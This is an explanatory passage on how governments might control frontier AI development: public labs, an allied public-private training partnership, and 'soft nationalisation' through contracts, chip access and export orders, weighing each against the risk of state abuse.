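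There are good reasons to doubt that a public lab would win many customers, but it could improve safety anyway. A regulator negotiating a delay with a company can't easily tell whether the company is exaggerating its losses. A government with its own lab would employ people who had trained and tested models themselves, and they would be harder to mislead. The lab could also publish its safety methods, since it would have no shareholders who wanted to keep them from rivals.

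A public lab a year behind would be less help with hazards that appear only in the newest models. It would also need a regulator separate from the ministry that ran it, because the ministry might otherwise write rules for competitors that favoured the lab. A public lab adds little to the danger of state abuse compared with nationalisation, because customers and researchers who distrust the government's model can go elsewhere.

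### An allied project

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies form a public-private partnership to train frontier models, starting with a pilot project and gradually absorbing other projects. His 2024 argument rests partly on cost. If trends continued, a training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, which very few companies could afford. A joint project could put the work in a few heavily guarded sites, and he thinks it would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or country.

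A partnership between governments would guard against abuse mainly by preventing any one of them from controlling the models alone. Suppose three governments decide independently and must all agree to each use. If each would approve an abusive use 10% of the time, all three would approve it only 0.1% of the time. But if each also wrongly objected to 10% of good proposals, the group would block 27% of them. The partners would also have to decide whether delaying a release for safety required everyone's consent. If it did, one impatient government could force the release. If any partner could order a delay, the partnership would be much more cautious than a national lab.

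Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less compelling if developers found cheaper ways to train advanced models. Models that anyone can download are now only months behind the frontier, so a guarded allied project would have a short lead over developers outside it. That lead might still be worth having for the most dangerous capabilities if the partners used it to prepare defences.

### Pressure without ownership

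A government can also gain control over a lab gradually while the lab stays privately owned. Some AI policy writers call this soft nationalisation, though the R Street Institute uses the phrase for equity stakes and profit-sharing. Officials might place staff inside a company, approve its customers, ration its access to chips or make contracts depend on changes to its models. Together, these steps can leave the owners with little say in how the company is run, even if each one looks like ordinary regulation or purchasing.

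In 2026 the United States used a contract dispute, a supply chain designation and an export order to influence what Anthropic sold and to whom. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, warns in *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* that when the federal government is a developer's regulator, customer, military partner and shareholder all at once, it becomes harder to tell public decisions from private ones. The institute thinks the greatest danger is that AI becomes "aligned with political power".

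In Djankov and colleagues' terms, this kind of pressure may be a poor tradeoff. It exposes a developer to some of the same abuse as ownership, because officials can threaten its contracts or its market for almost any reason. Yet it reduces private harm less than ownership might, since officials still don't control what happens inside the lab. A licensing law with stated grounds for refusal and a prompt hearing would let officials stop a dangerous model almost as quickly and make it harder for them to punish a developer they merely disliked.
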